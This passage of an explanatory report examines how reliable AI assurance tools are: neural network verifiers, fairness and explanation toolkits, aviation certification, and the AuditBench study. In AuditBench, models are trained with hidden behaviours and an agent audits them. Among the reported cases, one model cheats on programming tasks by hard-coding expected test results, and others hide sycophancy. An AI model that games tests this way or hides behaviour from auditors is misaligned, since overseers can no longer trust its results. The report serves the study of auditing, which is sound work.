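Tools that look inside the model did worse than the best of these. Steering changes the model's internal state as it writes. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they did not have, so the agent followed false leads. Sparse autoencoders and a similar method called the logit lens helped little. On the models trained with documents and supervised training, the five tools of this kind raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

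The training method mattered about as much as the tool. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on models trained with documents and supervised training, but 22.2% on models trained with conversations and KTO. On the conversation and KTO models, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. A developer who had tested a tool only on the models with the higher success rate could have badly overestimated it.

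Petri's effect varied widely between behaviours, which the overall result doesn't show. With Petri's transcripts, the agent found the habit of deferring to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 without them, but it found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60 without them. Sheshadri and colleagues used Petri's first version with its 106 default instructions, which are mostly about high-stakes sabotage, so the result may not apply to a team that writes instructions for its own concerns. The comparison isn't fully independent, since six of the 11 people behind AuditBench also worked on Petri, but the result they published is unfavourable to Petri.

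### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the investigator agent. They collected the tool's output on fixed inputs and asked a language model how much the output revealed. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. The transcripts suggest three causes.

The agent never used plain text completion, a useful tool, in two thirds of the audits that offered it. The batch version of text completion reliably exposed certain behaviours, but with the plain version the agent found them in only about 15% of audits.

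Some tools distracted the agent. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as without them. In half of those audits, it used its questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

The agent also misread good evidence. One model was trained to become more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this behavior, but the agent mistook it for flattery. Another model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output of programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

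Developers have to test an auditing tool together with whoever will use it. If an agent opens a tool in only one audit out of three, the tool can't help in the other two, however good it is. Packaging can matter more than the underlying technique, as the batch tools show. The gap may shrink with better agents, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model and was not the strongest available.

AuditBench measures only missed detections. Every model in it has a hidden behaviour, and the agent is not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right, so AuditBench does not measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a normal model. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident in ordinary training, because the narrow training used to plant them leaves clear traces inside a model.

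Even so, the success rates help to show how much an audit that finds nothing should reassure a team. If the team thinks there is a 50% chance that a model hides a bad behaviour, and its audit finds such behaviours 22.2% of the time and never raises a false alarm, then finding nothing lowers that chance only to about 44%.

### Checking the evaluation software

NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it covers choosing a benchmark, running the evaluation, and reporting the results, and its use is voluntary. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presses NIST to take account of research on how reliably agents perform. The network's guidance builds on this draft and refers evaluators to the UK AI Security Institute for methods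 of drawing out a model's abilities and analysing logs. Its main checks on the software are:

- Start with small runs, and fix any errors before paying for a full one.
- Keep the complete logs of both the model and the judge, with the model's version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the code.
- Compare the judge's grades with people's on a representative sample, and do the same for any program that scans transcripts.
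- Read transcripts, especially of failed runs and odd results.

These are sensible and mostly cheap, but the network does not say which an evaluator with little money should do first. The guidance covers automatically graded tests of ability. It does not cover tests of safeguards, and it refers readers elsewhere for the extra problems that agents raise.

Evaluators could check their software on cases with known answers, as the BMW team did when it planted faults to check its model checker. An agent that does nothing should score zero, and one that submits the reference solution should score 100%. Running the do-nothing agent would have revealed that τ-bench accepted empty responses. Submitting the reference solution would expose tests that fail because of the wrong version of Python, but not tests that are too strict, because the reference solution passes those by design.

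Transcripts can reveal faults that no score would show. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts from AuditBench for unplanned behaviour. In 20.3% of them, the audited model finished its reply and then invented a message from the user. Almost all of these transcripts came from models trained with KTO. The cause was a bug in the training data, where on average 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. In the worst-affected model, the share of replies that the detector flagged for invented messages fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms.

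## Whether people draw correct conclusions from the tools

To learn from a tool, a user has to install it, state the right property, choose settings, read the result and act on it. A mistake at any of these steps can lead to a wrong conclusion even if the tool has no bugs. The investigating agent in AuditBench misread good evidence. People who use verifiers and fairness toolkits have similar trouble, often before they get a result.

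### Getting a verifier to run

Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) give a frank account of trying to use these tools in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*. They built a small robot car that follows a Lego road. Its network, which has 234,136 parameters, takes a 112×112-pixel greyscale image and outputs the coordinates of the track's centre. They wanted to prove that small changes to an image would move those coordinates only slightly.

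They had already shrunk the images to keep the network small enough for a verifier. α,β-CROWN would still have needed modification, because their network outputs coordinates instead of choosing a class. They then tried DNNV, which offers one interface to several verifiers but needed old versions of Python and other packages. They managed to install four of its verifiers and ran each on the same property.

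| Verifier | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| BaB | Unsupported network | 0.3 seconds |
| ERAN | "unknown" | 5.0 seconds |
| nnenum | Error, "Return code: 1" | 0.7 seconds |
| Reluplex | Unsupported network | 0.4 seconds |

The two "unsupported" messages at least point to the cause, which Bukhari and colleagues identify as the network's max-pooling and tanh layers. A user cannot tell from nnenum's error code whether to change the network, the property or the installation.

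Installation has probably become easier since then. Ladner and colleagues required every entrant in VNN-COMP 2026 to supply scripts that install the tool automatically, and they published the competition's test platform so that anyone can run it on their own server.

Licences are still a burden. The seven highest-ranked tools in 2026 all involve one, according to their developers' descriptions. The descriptions of NeuralSAT, vibecheck and Bright list Gurobi, and α,β-CROWN needs it for certain benchmarks. NNV and CORA need MATLAB. PyRAT is closed-source, though researchers can get a free academic licence. The highest-ranked tool that needs no licence is n2v, in eighth place. The NNV team wrote it in Python partly so that more people would adopt it. It proved 632 properties in the main track, about a third as many as the winner.

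### How far a non-expert might get

Competition results show how verifiers perform when their own developers choose the settings. Some developers adapt the settings to each benchmark. NNV's team, for instance, chooses which kind of analysis to try first based on the size of the network and its input. Ladner and colleagues list reducing this tuning among their aims for future competitions.

Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple to show roughly what non-experts can achieve. It runs a standard attack to look for a counterexample. If the attack fails, it computes bounds with CROWN and then with a version of CROWN that tunes the bounds, and it returns "unknown" if neither settles the question. It doesn't use branch and bound, needs no licence, and ran in the competition without a graphics card. It settled 1,551 questions, about half the winner's 3,164. The table compares the two tools on five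 of the 24 benchmarks and overall.

| Benchmark | Counterexamples, SuperSimple / α,β-CROWN | Proofs, SuperSimple / α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 38 / 47 | 54 / 139 |
| Control systems (cersyve) | 6 / 6 | 0 / 6 |
| Image classifiers (CORA) | 126 / 127 | 21 / 25 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 33 / 33 | 0 / 127 |
| Classifiers trained to be verifiable | 11 / 11 | 0 / 27 |
| Whole main track | 1,007 / 1,182 | 544 / 1,982 |

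Proofs account for 89% of the gap, so a very simple tool is nearly as good for finding faults but misses most of the proofs.

A real beginner would probably do worse than SuperSimple, because the competition supplied the networks and property files, and Kaulen is an expert who helps run the competition. A tool can also be easy to use and powerful without being trustworthy. NeuralSAT's developers say that it works on all the benchmarks without tuning, and it settled 2,637 questions, or 83% of the winner's total, but it also gave 94 incorrect results.

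Bad settings are a particular problem when the tool still returns a plausible result, as happened with the low token limit in Epoch AI's pilot experiment.

### Pedestrians and pixels

The requirement that a car brake whenever a pedestrian is less than 20 metres ahead is easy to understand, but a verifier can't use it. Li and colleagues explain that α,β-CROWN needs the region of inputs to be a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. A camera's inputs are pixel values, and nobody can write down limits on them that include every picture of a pedestrian and exclude everything else.

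*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* explains that, in most cases, the inputs a network will meet in use have no precise mathematical definition. The usual substitute is a set of labelled photographs and slightly altered versions of each. The proof then covers only those images, and not, for example, a pedestrian in a different coat. Bukhari and colleagues conclude that such proofs give no real guarantee for unseen data.

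Even this limited property takes work to state. For the Lego car, the requirement that both coordinates move by less than δ must be written as four conditions, an upper and a lower limit for each coordinate. In the competition's original format, robustness around one image with 792 inputs takes a couple of thousand lines, although the mathematical definition fits on one line. A person is unlikely to notice one wrong number in a file that long.

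Another approach puts an image generator in front of the network. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses a generator that draws a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead and passes the picture to a second network. The two together have only five inputs, including the distance, so the user can state limits on distance instead of on pixels. This is much closer to the original requirement. However, the proof covers only the pictures that the generator can draw, and somebody has to show that these resemble the images the camera will produce.

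### Writing the property in metres

Specification languages can do more when the network's inputs are measurements. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) presents such a language and illustrates it with a car in a crosswind.

The car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide. At each step, a network receives the current sensor reading *x* and the previous one *y*, both in metres from the centre of the road. It outputs *c*, a change in the car's sideways speed. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per step, and each reading is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. The car must never leave the road.

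This requirement concerns the whole car, so the first job is to find out what it demands of the network. In the model of the car's motion, the next position works out as

*c* + 2*x* − *y* + (change in wind) − 2 × (error in *x*) + (error in *y*)

The last three terms add up to at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. If the network keeps *c* + 2*x* − *y* between −1.25 and 1.25, the next position is less than 3 metres from the centre, and the car is still on the road. This must hold for all readings up to 3.25 metres from the centre, because the reading for a car at the edge of the road may be 0.25 metres too far out.

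An engineer who knows nothing about neural networks can check that reasoning. But the network works with scaled inputs, in which −4 metres becomes 0 and 4 metres becomes 1. In those units, the verifier has to prove that

2.75 < *c* + 16*x*′ − 8*y*′ < 5.25

for all *x*′ and *y*′ between 0.09375 and 0.90625. This is the same property, but hardly anyone could tell by looking at it whether it keeps the car on the road.

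With Vehicle, the user writes the property in metres and adds the scaling formula, and the program does the conversion. Vehicle also uses the same text to produce a training objective for the network and a statement for a theorem prover such as Agda. Without Vehicle, the user has to write the property separately for each of these tools and judge informally whether the versions agree.

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) connects Vehicle to four theorem provers and proves the crosswind result in each. It also proves that a model of a medical device with a neural controller stays safe for an unlimited time, whereas tools that analyse a network and its surroundings together usually cover only a fixed period.

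Vehicle also checks the sizes of arrays before verification starts, which catches some common mistakes. CAISAR lacks this check but works with many more verifiers. Neither language solves the problem of defining a pedestrian, because no formula connects a person in a photograph to a network's inputs in the way that one connects metres to the inputs of the crosswind network.

### Reading the answer

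After the four failures, Bukhari and colleagues tried NNV, which has a simpler interface. They gave it an image and a permitted change, and it returned limits on the two coordinates. With a permitted change of 0.001 per pixel, the limits on the horizontal coordinate were 9 and 107, in an image only 112 pixels wide. With a change of 0.01, they covered the whole image.

They took this as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes. It may be, but the result doesn't establish that, because limits of this kind can be much wider than the range of outputs the network produces, as they were for the toy network. Attacking the image is one way to learn more. If the attack moved the coordinate by 50 pixels, the network would certainly be sensitive, whereas a failed attack would make loose limits the more likely explanation.

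The result also didn't help in deciding what to do next. Bukhari and colleagues had built the robustness requirement into the training of a second network. On images altered by an attack, this network met the requirement far more often than the first, but NNV's limits for it were slightly wider, so a team relying on those limits alone might have abandoned a change that worked.

A definite answer can also mislead. Suppose a user wants a pixel value to lie between 0.2 and 0.4 but swaps the two limits in the property file, so that the value must be at least 0.4 and at most 0.2. No input can satisfy both limits, so no counterexample exists and the correct answer is "unsat", which is also what the user sees after a real proof.

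Research on other verifiers suggests that experience doesn't remove these difficulties. *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools* (2026) surveyed 16 experienced users of programs such as Tamarin and ProVerif, which prove properties of security protocols. The users reported trouble checking that a formal model matched the intended protocol, finding out why a proof was slow or never finished, and interpreting failed proofs. A background in programming and model checking helped them reason about problems, but they still needed knowledge specific to these tools.

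The survey relied on self-reports, and people can't report a misreading they didn't notice, so it is better evidence about frustration than about wrong conclusions. A direct test would show users a result, ask what they can conclude from it, and count the correct answers. It would also need more people, because if 12 of 16 users answered correctly, the share in the wider population could plausibly be from about 48% to 93%.

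### Explanations that people trust too much

Users of explanation toolkits risk trusting them too much, because these tools nearly always return something that looks informative. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) describes a survey of data scientists in which a large proportion overtrusted the explanations, especially those from widely used tools. It adds that people tend to take SHAP's charts at face value, and that data scientists accept an explanation more readily when it fits what they already believe about their model.

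The toy network shows how a correct explanation can lead to a wrong conclusion. Its output is the absolute value of *x*. LIME's simple model would show the output rising with *x* near *x* = 0.5 and falling as *x* rises near *x* = −0.5. Each explanation is correct for its own input. A user who sees only the first and concludes that a larger *x* always raises the output is wrong about the negative half of the network's input range.

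People can make a similar mistake when they move a fairness measure from one setting to another. American employment officials introduced the four-fifths rule in 1978 to detect unfair hiring. Under the rule, it is a concern if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's. Suppose a bank applies the rule to a fraud detector that clears 98% of customers in one group and 94% in another. The ratio is 0.96, so the detector passes. But it flags 2% of the first group and 6% of the second, a rate three times as high.

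### The World Privacy Forum's review

Doubtful measures can spread through official guidance. In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed AI governance tools for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. They use the term to cover questionnaires and written guidance as well as software. Andrews, in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, reports that Kaye and Dixon looked closely at 18 tools used in Australia, Canada, Dubai, Ghana, Singapore, the UK and the US.

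Kaye and Dixon checked whether each tool mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures that researchers had criticised: the four-fifths rule, SHAP and LIME. Seven of the 18 tools (more than 38%) did, and six of the 18 referred to SHAP or LIME. Researchers object that SHAP and LIME usually explain a single output, so they can mislead people who use them to explain a whole complex model.

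This criterion counts a document that mentions SHAP in passing the same as software that relies on it, so the 38% is not the share of tools that give wrong results. Andrews's summary that more than a third had "critical flaws" goes further than the count supports. The review is better evidence that official bodies refer readers to methods without explaining where they apply. For example, a fairness assessment method from Singapore's financial regulator mentions Aequitas, a toolkit that refers to the American hiring rule.

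### What a catalogue listing tells a user

The review also covered a large public catalogue of AI tools that Dixon had helped to create and that is run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Kaye and Dixon found at least 12 entries that used or mentioned the criticised measures, and Andrews puts the number at 15.

Karine Perset of the OECD told Andrews that her organisation agreed with the concerns. She said it could not vet every tool and did not endorse the ones it listed, but was working on a way for people to report problems. This would help with faults that somebody has already noticed, but a newcomer choosing a tool from the list would still not know whether anyone had checked it for faults.

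The OECD's *Tools for Trustworthy AI* sets out what each entry in a list of tools should record, including the tool's developer, intended users, cost and expected benefits, and how the developer keeps it up to date. None of the fields is for evidence that the tool works. The closest is "maturity", where the highest level is use in several projects, but popularity is a poor substitute for testing, particularly if people already trust well-known tools too much.

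The database of verifiers that support VNN-LIB involves a little more checking, because it confirms that each tool starts. Either catalogue could be much more useful with a field for results on problems with known answers. This might hold a verifier's score on SoundnessBench or, for a fairness toolkit, a set of decisions with a known bias and the value that each measure should return.

### Simple defaults and unearned confidence

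There are good reasons to make these tools simpler. A team that can't install a verifier gets no benefit from it, and a result that depends on a developer's private knowledge of the settings is hard for anyone else to reproduce. But simpler tools may also attract people who don't understand the results. A user who only pressed a button may see the answer "proved" without knowing what the property leaves out, which they would probably know if they had spent a week writing it.

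Making it easier to search for counterexamples carries little risk of misleading users, because they can check whatever the tool finds by running the network on it, and SuperSimple shows that simple methods already find most counterexamples. Making it easier to produce proofs, coverage percentages and fairness scores is riskier, because a wrong answer can look just like a correct one.

Developers could build safeguards into the default settings instead of leaving them to experts. Before trying a proof, a verifier could confirm that the permitted region contains at least one input, which would catch the swapped limits. It could then reverse the required outcome and check that the answer changes, much as the BMW team did with its model checker. These checks would usually take much less time than the proof.

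Tools could also word their results more clearly. Instead of "unsat", a tool could print that the network keeps the label "pedestrian" for this one photograph if no pixel changes by more than two brightness levels, assuming exact arithmetic. If the printed limit were a hundredth of a brightness level, an engineer who knows cameras would immediately see that something was wrong. The tool could also label the result as a proof, a probability or a failed search.

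## What certifiers of AI systems can take from these tools

A verifier's answer describes a mathematical function, but a certifier has to decide whether a machine is safe enough to use. Getting from one to the other requires an argument, and most of that argument has to come from outside the tool.

### From a requirement to a verdict

Suppose an airline uses a neural network to estimate how many more hours a bearing will last, and its staff replace any bearing with an estimate below 50 hours. The safety requirement is that no bearing stays in service with fewer than 10 hours left. Before accepting a verifier's "proved" as evidence for this, a certifier has to believe five claims:

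1. The requirement holds if the network's estimate is below 50 hours for every bearing that has fewer than 10 hours left.
2. Every such bearing produces sensor readings inside a known region *C*.
3. The property file correctly states that the estimate is below 50 for all readings in *C*.
4. The verifier's proof is correct.
5. The program that the airline runs gives the same estimates as the network that the verifier analysed, or close enough.

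A sound verifier shows only whether the proof is correct. The team can check the property file for wrong units and allow for rounding in the running program. The claim about the region *C* is harder to check because it concerns bearings, so no analysis of the network can establish it. If some bearings crack without vibrating much, their readings may lie outside *C*, and the network can predict 500 hours for them without violating the property.

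If the five claims were independent and the certifier were 95% confident in each, confidence in the whole argument would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%. A perfect verifier would raise that only to about 81%, by making one claim certain.

### What 1,000 proofs cover

Nobody can write down *C* for a camera, so teams usually verify local robustness instead. Suppose a verifier proves that a pedestrian detector keeps its decision on each of 1,000 photographs when no pixel changes by more than two brightness levels. A photograph taken a second after one of these will differ by more than that in many pixels, so none of the 1,000 proofs applies to it, even if the verifier is sound.

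The team can still treat the photographs as a sample. If it drew them at random from the scenes the car will meet, and the verifier proved robustness for 940 of the 1,000, the verifier would probably succeed on about 94% of new scenes, give or take 1.5 percentage points. Even if the verifier succeeded on all 1,000, it could still fail on as many as 0.3% of new scenes. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 10 million in about 93 hours, and 0.3% of those is 30,000. These rates are statistical estimates, not proofs, even though the data came from a verifier.

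The estimate also requires a representative sample, and the tools that check whether a sample is representative are much weaker than verifiers. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes a two-year project for EASA, the European aviation regulator, that tested many such tools. The project identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. None of the tools could isolate even a few of these factors, and an expert had to interpret every result. The tools gave some useful information about images and tables of numbers, but nothing helpful about speech.

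The MLEAP Consortium also warns about formulas meant to predict how well a network will do on new data. For some of these formulas, networks with better values tend to do worse, so relying on those values would leave a certifier worse off than ignoring them.

### Collins Aerospace's maintenance networks

The bearing example simplifies a real case. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, trained three convolutional networks to estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from successive sensor readings. Kirov and Rollini offered the networks to other researchers as a test for verifiers in *Benchmark* (2024), and VNN-COMP still uses them. According to Ladner and colleagues, the networks have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters and between 400 and 800 inputs. In the 2026 competition, verifiers had to answer 62 questions about the networks, with an average time limit of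 just under six minutes per question.

The questions concern three kinds of property. If *f*(*x*) is the estimated life for the readings *x*, they are roughly:

- Robustness: |*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ *d*, where *x*′ differs from *x* by 5% to 40% in between 2 and 16 readings, and *d* is the largest acceptable change in the estimate.
- Monotonicity: *f*(*x*′) ≤ *f*(*x*), where *x*′ shifts the readings by 5% to 20% in a direction that indicates more wear.
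- If-then: *a* ≤ *f*(*x*) ≤ *b* whenever every reading lies within its stated range.

The robustness and monotonicity properties are local, and a script generates them around randomly chosen points in the test data. Each robustness property lets at most 16 of at least 400 readings (4% or less) vary and holds the rest fixed, so it does not cover a fault that disturbs every sensor at once.

A useless network can also have these two properties. One that always answered "500 hours" would be perfectly robust and would satisfy the monotonicity formula. A good network with 100 hours added to every estimate would also meet both requirements, which is more worrying because its answers would look sensible. Kirov and Rollini aptly call stability and monotonicity non-functional requirements, since neither concerns whether the estimate is right.

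An if-then property can catch both faults. It matches the hazard most closely of the three, since an engineer can choose input ranges that indicate heavy wear and require a low estimate for them. It also covers every input in those ranges, rather than only the inputs near one test point. But wide ranges make the verifier's bounds looser, and narrow ranges exclude more of the worn components.

Collins's engineers wanted stability and monotonicity to hold everywhere, not only near the test data. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) explain that they replaced each global property with local ones at the test data points, because existing tools could handle those efficiently. They then combined a method that computes guaranteed bounds with a simulation-based search for counterexamples.

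The argument fails at the step that replaces the global property with local ones. In a footnote, Kirov and colleagues leave to future work both evidence that the replacement is feasible and mathematical limits on the error it introduces. Without these, every local proof could succeed while the network is still unstable between the test points.

Dividing the whole input space into small regions and verifying each one is feasible for systems with few inputs. The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu has five, so dividing each into ten intervals gives 100,000 regions. With 400 inputs, the same division gives 10⁴⁰⁰ regions, which is too many to verify.

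How much this matters depends on what the airline does with the estimate. If the airline uses it to schedule inspections on the ground, a person may still notice a worn bearing. Ladner and colleagues mention that such a network could also show pilots the health of components during flight. The proofs would be the same, but there would be far fewer other ways to catch an error.

### What ForMuLA concluded

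EASA and Collins used the same kind of estimator in their joint project ForMuLA ("Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance"), which reported in April 2023. Learning assurance is EASA's name for the evidence that a team trained and checked a network properly. It replaces some of the evidence that requirements and readable code provide for ordinary software.

EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can help meet certification objectives on a network's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. The objectives come from EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA's stability objectives cover both the learning algorithm and the trained network. A learning algorithm is stable if a small change in the training data produces a similar network. A verifier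 analyses one trained network, so its proofs apply directly only to that network.

The word "robustness" has more than one meaning, which can mislead certifiers. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a presentation by one of the Collins researchers, uses "stability" for the response to small changes around training points, which verification researchers call local robustness. It uses "robustness" for the response to inputs near the edge of the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which engineers designed the system. A team could therefore prove what a verifier's manual calls robustness, file the proof under the robustness objective, and have no evidence about how the system responds near the edge of the domain.

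The project's limits are as important as its conclusion:

- It demonstrated the methods on one application, whose output supports maintenance on the ground.
- It used statistical methods alongside formal ones, for example to assess the quality of the data.
- It recommends no particular tool.
- It says that the tools' scalability and applicability need further development, especially for networks with many inputs.

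Collins also had a commercial interest in the result. Cofer lists "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area" among the project's goals. The regulator's participation makes the conclusion more credible than a vendor's white paper, but agreeing that formal methods could serve an objective falls far short of accepting a particular proof from a particular verifier.

### Certification at the lowest level

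A network can satisfy an aviation standard without any formal proof if its failure would do little harm. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) reviews each objective in the existing standards for level D software, whose worst failure is minor, and concludes that a team can meet every applicable objective by ordinary means.

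They assume that the network does not learn in flight and that engineers train it before software development begins. The software team receives the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, a design detailed enough to turn directly into code. DO-178C normally requires developers to trace each requirement through the design to the code and tests, which nobody can do for thousands of trained weights. But at level D the standard has no objectives for low-level requirements, so developers don't have to trace the weights.

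The test coverage problem disappears in the same way. DO-178C has 43 verification objectives, but only nine apply at level D, and Dmitriev and colleagues exclude two of them. One concerns separating software of different levels, which does not arise in their example. The other concerns parameter files, which change how software behaves without changing its code.

The second exclusion matters to certifiers because it determines whether the project can comply with the standard. If the team stored the weights in a parameter file, the standard would require it to verify all the behaviour that results from the file. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network, so they do not treat the weights as parameter data, although the network would behave identically either way.

 

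Dmitriev and colleagues' result depends on how little the standard requires at level D, and it is not evidence that anyone can show what the network will do. Cofer suggests that a level D project should also describe the operational design domain, the training and verification data, and the network's basic architecture. This would take little work and would give the certifier something to question. Dmitriev and colleagues leave higher levels, where traceability and coverage matter, to future work.

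### Ready for narrow components, or too far from the hazards?

Cofer argues that simple networks could support aviation functions up to level A, where a failure may be catastrophic. Such a network would have a few sensor inputs, each a single number with a known minimum and maximum. The team would need to follow a full learning assurance process and show that training introduced no unintended behaviour. They could show this with formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. Complex networks, such as those that interpret images, "will not yet be able to satisfy these objectives".

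The best evidence for this position is a study that Cofer summarises, in which he, Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev used the verifier Marabou to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network. When two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned its own aircraft away, as expected. But Marabou also found a case in which the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, and an engineer can see why that matters without knowing any theory of neural networks.

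Critics reply that the properties are too far from the real hazards. Bukhari and colleagues, who built the Lego-following robot car, concluded that proofs around known images give no real guarantee for unseen ones. Even a property with an obvious meaning may cover only one decision. A collision-avoidance network can give acceptable advice at every step and still steer two aircraft toward each other over a minute, because the outcome also depends on how the aircraft move and how the other pilot reacts.

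Verifiers have improved since Cofer spoke in 2023, but this has answered only the objection to complex networks that concerns their size. A separate Collins benchmark in the 2026 competition has 1.2 million inputs, and the organisers allowed an average of an hour for each of its six questions. A faster verifier would settle more of these questions, but it would not help anyone define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

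The critics are right about cameras, and Cofer is right about some narrow components, but being narrow is not enough to make a component suitable for formal proof. The crosswind controller that Daggitt and colleagues verified takes two measurements, and they had a formula for the car's motion, so they could prove that the network's property keeps the car on the road. The maintenance networks take hundreds of measurements, and nobody has an exact formula that connects sensor readings to the moment a bearing fails. Formal proof therefore supports a much stronger safety argument for the crosswind controller than for the maintenance networks, although both are small.

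A designer can also reduce how much the argument depends on the network. Cofer describes a flight demonstration in which a network and a conventional backup planner each generated a plan to avoid another aircraft. Separate software predicted where each plan would lead and selected one, and the team tested it with a deliberately defective network. The certifier can then concentrate on the selection software, which is easier to analyse than the network. This works when ordinary software can check the network's output, as it can with flight paths. It is much less useful for a pedestrian detector, because software that could reliably identify the detector's mistakes would need to be good at detecting pedestrians itself.

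### What AI-specific standards require of tools

A certifier who looks for AI-specific rules on verification tools will find drafts, general objectives and references to older standards.

EASA is furthest along in aviation. In November 2025 it proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that the proposal was awaiting the agency's responses. A further proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also released a new issue of its guidance, which now extends to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. The guidance sets objectives for applicants but doesn't specify which tools to use, so the applicant and the certifier have to agree on the tools.

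The aviation industry's own standard is late. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked since 2019 on ED-324/ARP6983, guidance for aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, the two bodies aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and the committee next meets on 7 December.

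For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on confidence in the software that developers use to build AI models, but it builds on the tool classification in ISO 26262. For industrial equipment, ISO/IEC TR 5469 discusses AI in relation to functional safety. It is a technical report and so contains no requirements, but its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification and can contain them.

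| Field | AI-specific document | Status | Tool rules to use meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | DO-330 |
| Cars | ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | ISO 26262, part 8 |
| Industrial equipment | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024, information only | IEC 61508 |

The draft specification ISO/IEC 42119-3 is the most directly relevant to these tools. It divides the field into formal methods, simulation and evaluation. It helps a team choose a method, but does not help them confirm that a particular verifier works.

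Certifiers can reasonably rely on the older rules up to a point. The rules require a project to consider what happens if a tool misses an error, and that question applies equally to a neural network verifier. But they were written for compilers and conventional test tools, so a project could follow them without ever mentioning that its verifier assumes exact arithmetic. A certifier can still ask about that assumption, or ask the project for results from the specific version of the verifier it used on problems with known answers.

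### Audits of general-purpose AI

The chain of claims is much weaker for a general-purpose language model, because nobody can state a property that means "does no serious harm". Auditors have to rely on evaluation harnesses, graders and investigating agents, so the quality of those tools largely determines what an audit can establish.

The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter, published in 2025, calls for model evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result is correct for the setting in which the evaluators obtained it. A broken grader or a token limit that cuts off answers would violate this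 requirement, so the code applies indirectly to the tools. But it sets no maximum error rate for graders and has no equivalent of tool qualification.

Another part of the code covers who is responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of that part, explains that a company must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. The people responsible must get enough staff, money, information and computing power. This could help with tools, since a team without enough computing power cannot run an evaluation often enough to find the evaluation's faults, but it does not ensure that anyone will look for them.

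Formal European standards could be more specific. If a company follows a harmonised standard, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Committees settle details like whether a standard demands evidence about testing software in drafts, and outsiders have had trouble following this work. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

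In the United States, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Internal controls are a company's own procedures, so standards for them need not cover the software an auditor brings. It is also awkward that the companies have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due.

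A company or regulator could test auditors without waiting for a standard. It could train hidden faults into copies of a model, as AuditBench did, and ask the auditors to find them with their usual tools. If they found the faults in 16 of 20 copies, their true success rate on faults of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, so 20 faulty copies would be enough to identify a very poor auditor but not to tell a good one from an average one. The test should also include copies with no planted fault, to reveal auditors who raise false alarms.
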